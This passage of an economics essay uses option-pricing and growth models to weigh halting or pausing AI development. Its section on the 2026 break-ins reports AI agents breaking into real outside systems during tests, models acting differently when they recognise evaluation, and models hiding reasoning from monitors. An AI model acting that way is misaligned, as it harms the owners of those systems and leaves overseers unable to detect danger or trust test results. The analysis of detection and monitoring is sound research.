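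As with the refundable ticket, being able to halt AI development later is a reason to continue it now, while being able to scale it up later is a reason to hold back. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, consider a firm that can later sell equipment or buy more. The right to sell is a put option, which encourages investment today because the firm can recover some of its money. The right to buy more is a call option, which discourages investment today because the firm can wait. Uncertainty makes both options more valuable, so it can raise or lower investment.

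In the 1995 working paper version, Abel and colleagues add a "Goldilocks principle": only moderately good or bad news matters to the decision to invest. If the news is bad enough that the firm would sell, it doesn't matter how much worse it gets, because the resale price limits the loss. Similarly, if a society were certain to halt AI development in time, its losses would be limited, and a disaster twice as large would be no extra reason to stop now. Many people who worry about AI would reject that conclusion, and they can do so consistently if they doubt that the halt would come in time.

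### Starting, stopping and starting again

A firm with the right to start a project should wait until the project is worth β₁/(β₁ − 1) times its cost. At 30% volatility, that multiple is (5/3)/(2/3) = 2.5. McDonald and Siegel's factor of two applies when σ² equals the interest rate and the project's value is not expected to rise or fall. Even if the firm expects that value to drop by a quarter over the coming year, it can be right to wait until benefits exceed costs by as much as 20%.

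| Volatility | Halt when *X* falls to | Value of the right to halt | Start when *X* rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 62.5 | 17.1 | 160 |
| 22.4% | 50 | 25.0 | 200 |
| 30% | 40 | 32.6 | 250 |

In the last column, a society that starts developing AI gives up the stopped state, which is worth 100. So a society that is already developing AI should carry on until *X* falls to 40, and one that has stopped should stay stopped until *X* reaches 250. If *X* is 100, each should keep doing what it is doing. Both sides of an argument about AI could cite this result in their favour, depending on which state they treat as the starting point.

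These thresholds assume that society can switch only once. If it could halt and restart freely, it would halt whenever *X* was below 100 and restart whenever *X* was above 100. Real halts fall between these two cases, because each switch costs something.

If the halt is permanent, the planner can account for the cost of halting, *K*, by subtracting it from *A*. *Optimal Randomization over Thresholds in an Abandonment Problem* (Delaney and Thijssen, 2021) similarly subtracts the cost of ending a product from the expenses the firm saves by stopping. If *K* is 20, as in the previous section, a halt yields 80 instead of 100. At 30% volatility, the threshold falls from 40 to 32 and the right is worth 22.5.

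Restarting also has a cost, because companies would have to rehire researchers, bring data centres back into use and win back investors. The planner now has to find both thresholds together, since the value of halting or restarting depends on how easily she can reverse the decision later. At each threshold, the gain from switching must equal its cost, and waiting for a slightly higher or lower *X* must not be any better. These conditions give four equations, which a computer can solve. The results below assume that *X* keeps moving during a halt, as new research changes the outlook.

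| Cost of halting and cost of restarting (each) | Volatility | Halt when *X* falls to | Restart when *X* rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 95 | 105 |
| 5 | 15% | 72 | 142 |
| 5 | 30% | 61 | 175 |
| 20 | None | 80 | 120 |
| 20 | 15% | 54 | 182 |
| 20 | 30% | 43 | 252 |

In the band between the two thresholds, neither halting nor restarting is worthwhile. Economists call this *hysteresis*, meaning that what society should do depends on what it did before as well as on current conditions. Suppose each switch costs 20 and volatility is 30%. A society that halted when *X* fell to 43 should stay halted even if *X* climbs back to 200, twice the value of the stopped state. This could still be the right policy even though it would look to an outsider like stubbornness, or like proof that the halt had become permanent. Most of the band's width comes from uncertainty. With switching costs of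 only 5, the band runs from 95 to 105 when *X* never changes, and from 61 to 175 at 30% volatility.

A cheaper restart also makes a halt easier to justify. When halting costs 20 and is permanent, the planner waits until *X* has fallen to 32. If she can restart for another 20, she halts at 43, and the right is worth 25.4 instead of 22.5. Keeping research teams and equipment ready to resume therefore serves both people who fear that a pause would turn into a long AI winter and people who want a halt to be a realistic choice.

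But not every model implies a reluctance to stop. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, found that a firm whose research might fail may abandon it quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a profit. In an earlier model by Dixit, by contrast, firms entering and leaving a market held on through losses. AI development is also research with unpredictable results, so the wide bands in the table may exaggerate how patient a planner should be.

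The planner also has to be able to observe *X*. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) applies the same kind of mathematics to an AI company that chooses between cheap, reversible patches and costly changes of direction, and also controls how often the public sees signals about performance and safety. If pausing those signals costs the company little enough, its best policy is to pause them when it is close to a major decision. A planner who relied on such disclosures would then know least about *X* when it might be about to change most.

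### A catastrophe with no fall beforehand

The formulas for halting depend on *X* falling smoothly. Gerber and Shiu assume that the price never jumps downwards, so the holder of a put can always act exactly at the threshold. Bad news about AI could easily come in jumps.

The right to halt can still be valuable after a jump past the threshold. If *X* drops overnight from 70 to 20 and society can still halt, it halts the next morning and gets 100 instead of 20. Delaney and Thijssen argue that when large jumps are possible, a fixed threshold may no longer be the best rule, and a firm may do better to start abandoning earlier, at random moments. Their paper is an unfinished draft and part of the proof is only a plausibility argument, so their claim is best treated as a conjecture.

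The analysis is different if halting no longer helps after the jump. McDonald and Siegel (1982) let a project's value drop to zero without notice, which makes the right to invest worthless. A risk-neutral firm should then act as if the interest rate were higher by the yearly probability of the drop.

The same method works for a halt. Suppose that continued development carries a 4% chance each year of a catastrophe that leaves nothing, and that *X* does not fall beforehand. For *X* to be worth 100 despite this risk, society must receive benefits of 9 a year instead of 5. With volatility at 30% and no switching costs, the equation becomes 0.045β(β − 1) = 0.09, so β₂ is −1. The planner should halt when *X* falls to 50 instead of 40, and the right is worth 25 instead of 32.6.

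In about a third of cases, the catastrophe comes before *X* falls to 50, so society never sees a reason to use its right to halt and gets nothing from it. In the other two-thirds, *X* falls to 50 first and society halts, which also prevents any later catastrophe.

Now suppose that society could still halt at the very moment of catastrophe and secure the full 100. The right would be worth about 52, and the planner would let *X* fall to 28 before halting. Because sudden catastrophe rules out this last chance, the right is worth about 27 less, a loss of more than half, and she should halt sooner, when *X* falls to 50.

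In the most extreme case, *X* has no volatility at all and the yearly chance of catastrophe is still 4%. *X* then stays at 100 until a catastrophe destroys everything, which has a 33% chance of happening within ten years. Yet the right to halt later is worth nothing, because the planner never gets bad news she could act on. She also learns nothing by waiting, since she already knows the risk and a decade without catastrophe does not change it. She can only compare *X* with *A* today and decide whether to continue at all.

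Tracking how well AI development is going can't replace looking directly for dangers like this, because profits, medical advances and economic growth could all keep rising until the end. The right to halt regains its value only if something else, such as a laboratory test or a smaller accident, reveals the danger while stopping can still help.

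## Learning by waiting, learning by building, and early warning

Researchers can learn about some dangers over time by studying existing systems, but other dangers become apparent only when millions of people use a system or a company builds a stronger one. Economists have modelled both kinds of learning, and whether they advise society to go slowly or to hurry depends largely on which kind they assume.

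### News that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that improves faster than the old one but may have disastrous uses. If disaster strikes, switching back would be better for every sector that uses the technology, but some can't. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however many sectors have adopted the technology, so a planner can learn just by waiting.

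A sector should adopt once the extra output from a year of use exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck that year:

**N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (D − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]**

*O* and *N* are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at the rates *g_O* and *g_N*. The current probability that a disaster is coming is μ, λ is the yearly rate at which it strikes if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. The term in square brackets is the cost of being stuck with the new technology. The sector loses its old output and suffers damages of *D* times its new output, minus that new output. Both losses last forever, so their present value is found by dividing each by the discount rate ρ minus its growth rate.

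At first the new technology is hardly better than the old one and the risk is at its highest, so no sector should adopt it. As the technology improves and years pass without a disaster, the sectors with the smallest potential damages should adopt first. Adoption then speeds up, because each time μ halves, the planner can accept roughly twice the potential damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years on average to strike. Adopters have a 50% chance of being stuck, and damages range from one to five times output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows by 2% a year. The formula then gives these adoption paths:

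| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Sectors adopting, if the technology grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting, if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | none | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | all | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | all | all |

The faster-growing technology starts to spread a little earlier but takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with about 43 for the slower one. It takes longer because damages grow along with the technology's abilities. Damages that start at 1 a year and grow by 2.6% a year forever have a present value of about 71, compared with 500 if they grow by 3.8%. The technology keeps improving while a sector waits, so a year's delay gives up only that year's extra output, which is small compared with the sector's later gains.

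Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows how much this depends on damages growing as the technology improves. If damages stay fixed, faster growth calls for faster adoption. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where damages are smaller than output. If limiting use slowed the technology's improvement, as it might when AI companies pay for research out of sales, the losses from waiting would be larger than in the model.

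A more reliable halt would speed up adoption in this example. The probability of being stuck, η, is in effect the probability that a halt fails. With growth of 2.6%, cutting η from 50% to 25% brings full adoption forward from year 43 to about year 34. Adoption could also be faster if the truth came out sooner. Shortening the average time before a disaster strikes from 20 years to five would, on its own, bring full adoption forward to about year 21.

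### News that comes from use

A regulator who waits may learn nothing if the harm appears only when the technology is in use. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in the short term but changes people's behaviour once it is widely used. Gans calls testing away from the public "lab learning" and argues that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend delay because they assume this kind of learning. If society instead learns by using a technology, it can have reason to adopt that technology sooner.

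Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 in each of two periods, but has a 35% chance of also doing 300 of damage in each. If a regulator releases it to everyone in the first period, the expected value for that period is 100 − 0.35 × 300 = −5. In Gans's model, full release reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If the regulator can then withdraw it if it is harmful, the second period has an expected value of 0.65 × 100 = 65, so full release is worth 60 in total. A regulator who never releases it gets zero.

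The answer changes if nobody can undo the release. Full release now loses 5 in each period. But releasing the technology to half its potential users is worth 10, even though that release can't be reversed either. It gives the regulator a 50% chance of discovering the harm if there is any, and if none appears, she can release the technology to everyone else with more confidence. In general, Gans finds that when release is irreversible, the chance to learn from use slows a regulator who would otherwise have gone ahead, and can speed up one who would have refused.

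Gans's argument concerns harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can suffer once and then correct. It does not extend to a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to apply the lesson. For such dangers, only lab learning is safe, and Gans suggests making it more precise, since it could be the cheapest way to learn.

A regulator can learn a lot about a system's risks from a small release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the chance of learning about these risks rises steeply with the first few users and more slowly after that. In one version of their formula, testing on 1% of the users needed for certainty gives a 10% chance of learning about the risks, and testing on 25% gives a 50% chance. They propose that the regulator either approve a system at once or require a trial with a limited group, then use the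 results to approve or withdraw it. Taxing developers for expected harm works less well, because optimistic developers underestimate the harm and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real trial of this sort. But they assume that some long-run harms don't appear in the short run, so even a good trial leaves uncertainty. If enough uncertainty remains, withdrawing a system can be right even when few problems appeared in the trial.

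### A speed limit that follows the evidence

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm raises the level of a technology step by step. The firm and the regulator both learn as the level rises and as time passes, though the firm may learn more. The firm is also more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains than society does or suffers less of the harm.

They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the level the technology may reach in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty but may not exceed it.

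Suppose a technology has levels from 0 to 4 and runs for two years. If it is safe, each level adds benefits of 10 a year. If it is dangerous, levels 1 to 4 cause yearly losses of 10, 40, 90 and 160. The probability of danger is 20%. After the first year, the regulator gets test results, which have a one-in-five chance of raising that probability to 60% and otherwise lower it to 10%.

If no results were coming, level 2 would be the best cap, worth 8 a year on average compared with 6 for level 1. Because results will arrive after the first year, the regulator should start at level 1 instead. There is an 80% chance that the results are good, in which case she raises the cap to level 4, which is worth 20 in the second year. If they are bad, she keeps the cap at level 1, and the technology loses 2 in the second year rather than the 16 it would lose at level 2. Over both years, starting at level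 1 is worth 21.6 on average and starting at level 2 is worth 20.8.

Leaving the cap alone after bad news is a halt, so a working speed limit includes a halt option.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about such limits. The first is that the limit is *robust*, meaning that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk appetites the model allows. To get this guarantee, the regulator must set the limit at the pace she would choose if she ran the technology herself. If the firm knows nothing that she doesn't, she cannot do better than that pace, so no rule can guarantee more. If the firm knows more, it can depart from her pace only by going slower. When a firm that cares less than society about the harm still chooses to slow down, society has even stronger reasons to want it to.

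The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule for the remaining time would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology has a finite number of levels, their speed limit is the only rule that is both time-consistent and robust. Any other robust rule must have the same cap, so it can differ only in the payments it attaches to levels below the cap. If those payments reward the firm for scaling up, the regulator will later want to remove the reward, because without it a firm with private bad news would stop sooner.

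Time-consistency matters for a halt because companies will ignore a threat that the regulator would later prefer to drop. The theorem assumes that the regulator's aims stay the same and that nobody can break the cap, so it doesn't apply if an election brings in a government with different priorities.

A common objection to halting AI development is that a halt also stops the learning that could show whether it was necessary. Koh and Sanguanmoo have some sympathy with this. In June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

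The objection is strongest against a halt that comes too early. In the example, staying at level 0 in the first year is worth only 8 over the two years if the tests need a working system to examine, and 16 if they don't. Starting at level 1 is better in both cases, because it combines a little learning from use with time to study the results. A halt at a higher level leaves researchers with existing systems to study, but without direct evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. A rising cap provides some of that evidence, though tests at level 1 may reveal little about a danger that first appears at level 4.

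Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to cases where a dangerous technology may become safe over time, as researchers find remedies and governments write rules. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in the extended model, and the regulator has a second reason to go slowly, because waiting can make the technology safer.

### Harm that arrives long after its cause

In these models, the regulator can generally treat a quiet year as good news, but it is much weaker evidence of safety if a catastrophe takes years to appear. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the problem to skating on thin ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, but the ice may hold for a while. The planner in their model can't see the crack, so she learns that something went wrong only when the ice breaks.

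The *legacy of the past* is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. Suppose a company takes a step in AI development that has a 10% chance of triggering one. If the harm would take one year to appear on average, a year without harm lowers that probability to 3.9%. If it would take five years, the probability falls only to 8.3%.

The legacy can grow even while nothing seems to go wrong. If companies take one such step every year, and consequences take an average of five years to appear, the probability that a catastrophe is already under way reaches about 28% after five quiet years. If development then stops and five more quiet years pass, that probability falls to about 12%. So a halt can teach us about earlier steps by giving their consequences time to appear. This partly answers the objection that stopping development stops learning.

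A planner who fears that a catastrophe is already under way might become more cautious, or might decide that caution is pointless. Liski and Salanié determine which by comparing two levels of the activity: the level at which she would stop experimenting if she always learned the results at once, and the level she would aim for if she knew that a catastrophe was coming.

If the second level is higher, holding back does little to reduce the damage. She may as well enjoy the benefits while they last, so a larger legacy makes her less cautious. If the second level is lower, cutting back now makes the catastrophe less severe, so a larger legacy makes her more cautious. She may then cut back for a time and resume after enough years without a catastrophe. Liski and Salanié give the example of a planner who imposes a strict early lockdown in a pandemic, then lets infections rise again.

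A halt to AI development might limit the damage from something that has already gone wrong if it kept flawed systems out of power grids and hospitals, or gave defenders time to find sabotage in existing software. It would do little against a system that had already spread beyond anyone's control. Liski and Salanié also assume that the planner can reverse the activity that creates the risk, which is much easier when that means imposing a lockdown than when it means withdrawing a published model.

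### The break-ins of 2026 as warnings

The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several break-ins by AI agents during tests that summer. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

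These were useful warnings because they involved models from four companies and came while people could still shut the agents down. They also revealed a weakness in the idea of lab learning. In Gans's model, the only drawback of lab learning is the time it takes, but here the tests themselves caused the break-ins. In Anthropic's cases, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

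The incidents are weaker evidence of danger the more likely they would have been if AI development were safe. In the worked example, where the probability of danger starts at 10%, halting is worthwhile only once that probability exceeds 20%. A warning can raise the probability that far only if the warning is more than 2.25 times as likely when development is dangerous as when it is safe. Suppose break-ins like these had a 90% chance of happening if development were dangerous, and a 50% chance if it were safe but testers were careless. They would then raise the probability of danger to about 17%, which is concerning but too low to justify a halt. Two independent warnings of that strength would raise it to 26%. The incidents of 2026 were probably not independent, since the companies run similar tests on models trained in similar ways.

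In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real person, unconnected with the test, did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer or may just behave better when they recognise a test.

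This problem, known as *evaluation awareness*, could lower the detection rate, *d*. If a dangerous model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the test produces no warning. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports more signs of evaluation awareness than before.

Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to catch trouble early, but it is becoming less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning and can better control what they do show. It adds that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing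 anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. If that continues, *d* will tend to fall as models become more capable, which is when a missed danger would do the most harm.

Capabilities are also harder to measure. METR tracks the length of the tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, on tasks that mostly involve software. At that rate, the length of task that the best models can handle grows by almost 80% during a three-month evaluation. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, so comparisons with human performance reveal less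 than they used to.

Even an observer who could see every advance might need many of them to notice that progress was accelerating. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study a mathematical model in which AI improvements arrive at random and each one speeds up the next. To tell this apart from steady progress, an observer needs about

**(12*z*²)^(1/3) × ℓ^(−2/3)**

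improvements. Here *z* depends on the error rate she will accept, and ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate after each improvement. With an error rate of 5% and the growth figures that Li and colleagues use for illustration, she needs about 29 improvements of 10% each. By then, capability has risen roughly fifteenfold. Their model is not a forecast, and real observers see much less than this imaginary one does.

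### What weaker detection does to the price

The worked example assumed a detection rate of 0.6, for which the imperfect halt was worth 9 before carrying costs. If the detection rate drops to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the expected harm that warnings let society avert drops from 30 to 15. The losses from false alarms stay the same. The price is then

0.5 × [15 − 9 − 20 × 0.12] = 1.8.

Halving the detection rate removes four-fifths of the option's value. The value reaches zero at a detection rate of 0.225. Below that rate, the planner should ignore warnings because too many of them are false.

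The detection rate could fall that low without a dramatic failure. For a warning to count, the danger must leave some sign, someone must notice and understand it, and the news must reach the planner before the irreversible step. If each step has an 85% chance of happening given the one before it, the detection rate is about 0.61. It falls to 0.30 if each chance is 67%, and to about 0.23 if each is 61%. Evaluation awareness makes signs rarer, hidden reasoning makes them harder to notice, and rapid progress leaves less time to act on them.

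Nobody has measured the real detection rate. The incidents of 2026 suggest it is well above zero for reckless behaviour that leaves traces on other people's computers. They are much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well until it has the chance to do serious harm. Evaluators may also improve, and some now have access inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

The absence of a warning is also less reassuring when detection is poor. With a detection rate of 0.3, it lowers the probability of danger from 10% to only about 8%, rather than to just under 5%.

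Raising the detection rate from 0.3 back to 0.6 would add 7.2 to the value of the option, so a government should be willing to spend up to that much on the improvement. The option's low price of 1.8 at the lower detection rate is therefore not a reason to neglect monitoring AI. Eliminating false alarms would add 5.4, as it did when detection was 0.6, but with detection at 0.3 that quadruples the option's value.

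## What a halt costs and saves in growth models

The worked example of a halt's value assumed that safe AI would bring a gain of 100 and dangerous AI a loss of 500. Economists and philosophers have tried to estimate such figures by weighing the growth and longer lives that AI might bring against the chance that it kills everyone. In some of their calculations a 97% risk of extinction is worth taking, while in others a 0.3% risk is too high. This disagreement comes mainly from how much people value extra wealth, extra years of life and future generations, and little of it is about AI itself.

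### Growth against survival

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, explains the simplest version of the model for non-economists. A planner decides in advance to run a powerful AI for *T* years. While it runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate *g* and humanity faces a yearly extinction risk *h*. When she shuts it down, both the growth and the risk end. She wants to maximise

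**e^(−hT) × u(c).**

The first factor is the probability that humanity survives. The second is the utility, or wellbeing, of a year of life at consumption *c*, which starts at 1 and grows to e^(gT). Running the AI a little longer raises utility in proportion to *g* × *c* × u′(*c*), where u′(*c*) is the utility of a little extra consumption. It also puts *h* × u(*c*) at risk. The planner should stop when these are equal, which happens when

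**u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/h.**

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. Survey estimates for the United States are about 6. If AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, *g*/*h* is 30, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 30 times their yearly consumption. With 10% growth and a 2% risk, *g*/*h* is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner never switches it on.

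How long it takes to get from 6 to 30 depends on the *curvature* of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility approaches a ceiling. With 30% growth and a 1% risk, the rule gives these results:

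| Curvature, γ | Years the AI runs | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 26 billion times | 55% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.4 times | 5% |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 times | 2.5% |

The first row shows what a standard assumption implies when economists apply it to explosive growth, but it shouldn't be taken literally. In the second row, people are only about four times richer when the planner stops. By then, additional wealth benefits them less, and they have more to lose by dying.

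The ceiling matters even more if AI could make everyone infinitely rich overnight. With γ at 2, life today has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so a planner who expected no other growth would accept a risk of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth only if that risk were below 1/7, or 14%. With γ at 3, the limit is 8%. With γ at 1, there is no ceiling, and she would accept any risk short of certainty.

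Longer lives can justify more risk than wealth can. Houlden describes a case from Jones in which AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own future by 1% a year. The doubling raises the value of a lifetime from 50 discounted years to 67. A planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 25% for this gain, even if extra consumption were worth nothing.

### Growth without AI, and a six-month pause

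By assuming that all growth stops when the AI does, the simple model makes halting look more expensive than it is. Houlden lets the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. If *n* is that rate, ρ is the discount rate and γ is 1, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth

**(g − n)/h − n/ρ**

times yearly consumption. The first term counts only the growth that AI adds. The second is there because extinction would now also destroy the ordinary growth still to come. With 10% growth under AI, a 1% risk and a discount rate of 4%, the threshold drops from 10 to 7.5, and the AI runs for 15 years instead of 40. Houlden, with γ slightly above 1, finds a drop from 37 years to 15. With stronger curvature, a planner who would have run this AI for a few years no longer switches it on at all. The change is much smaller when AI brings 30% growth.

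Houlden then models a six-month pause that reduces the yearly risk of running the AI from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. During the pause the economy grows by 2% instead of 30%. The result ranges from a 3.27% gain in the discounted value of the future to a loss of about 0.4%. The pause helps only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is also low or the risk falls to 0.9%. Low curvature favours a pause, even though it also makes growth more valuable, because a planner with low curvature runs the AI for decades and so benefits from the lower yearly risk for much longer.

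When Houlden let the planner choose the length of the pause, the original table showed no pause as the best choice in most cases. Houlden added a correction in August 2025 because the code had sometimes returned a pause that was better than slightly shorter or longer ones but not the best overall. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table, so the table is poor evidence that pauses are rarely worthwhile.

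### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the benefits in years of life. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07% a year, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it immediately therefore lengthens the average life if the probability *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

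(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the medical promise. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. If researchers can make AI safer in the meantime, the planner also has to decide how long to wait. Bostrom credits a simple rule for this to Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Let *m* be the yearly background risk while society waits, and *P* the probability of catastrophe at launch. The chance of getting through both the wait and the launch is

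**e^(−mt) × (1 − P).**

Waiting raises this product as long as the probability of a safe launch, 1 − *P*, grows at a yearly percentage rate above *m*. If *P* shrinks at a steady yearly rate *r*, the planner should wait until *P* falls to *m*/(*m* + *r*). In Binder's example, the risk of deployment falls by 10% a year and the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, so she should wait until *P* is about 1%. If *P* starts at 20%, that takes about 30 years.

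Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals as the background risk, which he puts at 2.5% a year. The same 20% AI risk, falling at the same 10% a year, then justifies a delay of only eight months. The two models make the same assumptions about AI and differ only in whether they count the people who die during the delay. Carlsmith's break-even range for a year of delay depends on the same choice.

Bostrom's formula gives these delays, in years:

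| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Delays tend to be longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. Waiting gains little if progress is very slow, and the research is soon finished if progress is very fast.

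The 2.5% death rate overstates how deadly waiting is. It is the constant rate that would leave people 40 years to live on average. The current rate is lower because most people die late in life. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the formula gives a best delay of about eleven years instead of eight months. The best delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

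Discounting can lengthen or shorten the wait. With a discount rate of 3%, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years, because most of the extra centuries of life lie far in the future and count for less. But if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life today, the planner launches at once, because an impatient person minds waiting for a better life even if she cares little about a longer one.

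### Why pause late, and how a pause can backfire

Bostrom argues that a pause is most useful just after developers build a system that could be deployed as superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then study the real system and use its abilities in their work. He assumes very rapid safety progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and diminishing returns after that.

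With a 20% risk, launching now gives someone alive today an 80% chance of reaching the long life. An early one-year pause that cuts the risk by a twentieth, to 19%, lowers that chance to 79%, because more people die waiting than the safety work saves. A late pause that halves the risk raises it to 88%. Bostrom therefore often recommends a late pause of a few months to a few years, and sometimes faster development beforehand to reach that stage sooner.

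This is an argument for a halt option that works late in development and at short notice. Hurrying towards that late stage is reasonable only if the pause is reliable and researchers can study the finished system safely. The second condition may not hold, since the break-ins of 2026 happened during tests.

Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes. Hardware and algorithms could go on improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. Enforcement might require a system of control that remains after it is no longer needed, and a temporary pause could become a permanent ban.

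Some of these problems would add to the cost of halting, *K*, while others would make a later halt less reliable. But most of the problems depend on how governments carry out a pause, so they are also reasons to prepare the means of halting carefully.

### Whose lives count

Bostrom says his analysis covers only the interests of people alive today, leaves future generations for later work, and does not imply any particular policy. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these caveats do not absolve Bostrom of responsibility, because he chose to publish this analysis first and policymakers may take it literally. Häggström also thinks the analysis ignores what people want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds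 superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

Existing people can also care about future generations, and even moderate concern lowers the highest acceptable risk. Suppose that they value the survival of later generations as much as 1,400 more years of their own lives, and that those generations will live equally well with or without superintelligence unless it kills everyone. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 97% to 49%. If they value later generations ten times as much, it falls to 9%, and if a hundred times as much, to 1%.

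Bostrom notes that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The calculation would then justify killing 97% of the population so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42 (3% of 1,400). Few people would accept that, so the 97% threshold is a poor guide to how much risk a society should take, even though it is a fair answer to a narrow question about average lifespan.

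### Paying to remove the risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, return to consumption. In their model, *transformative AI*, which does every economically valuable task better than people, takes over and speeds up growth, but may cause human extinction. Without it, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. They calculate how large a risk of immediate extinction a planner would accept for faster growth. The second column of this table holds their results for 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%:

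| Curvature, γ | Highest risk accepted by Growiec and Prettner's planner | The same if a year of life is worth 6 times consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner consider a curvature of 1.5 realistic and conclude that society should develop such AI only if the risk is below 0.28%. That result depends as much on the value they place on a year of life as on curvature. They set utility to zero at a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption, far more than the 6 times that Jones takes from surveys. When the calculation is repeated with Jones's value, in the last column, the highest acceptable risk at the same curvature rises to 16%, still well below the risk that many people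 who work on AI expect.

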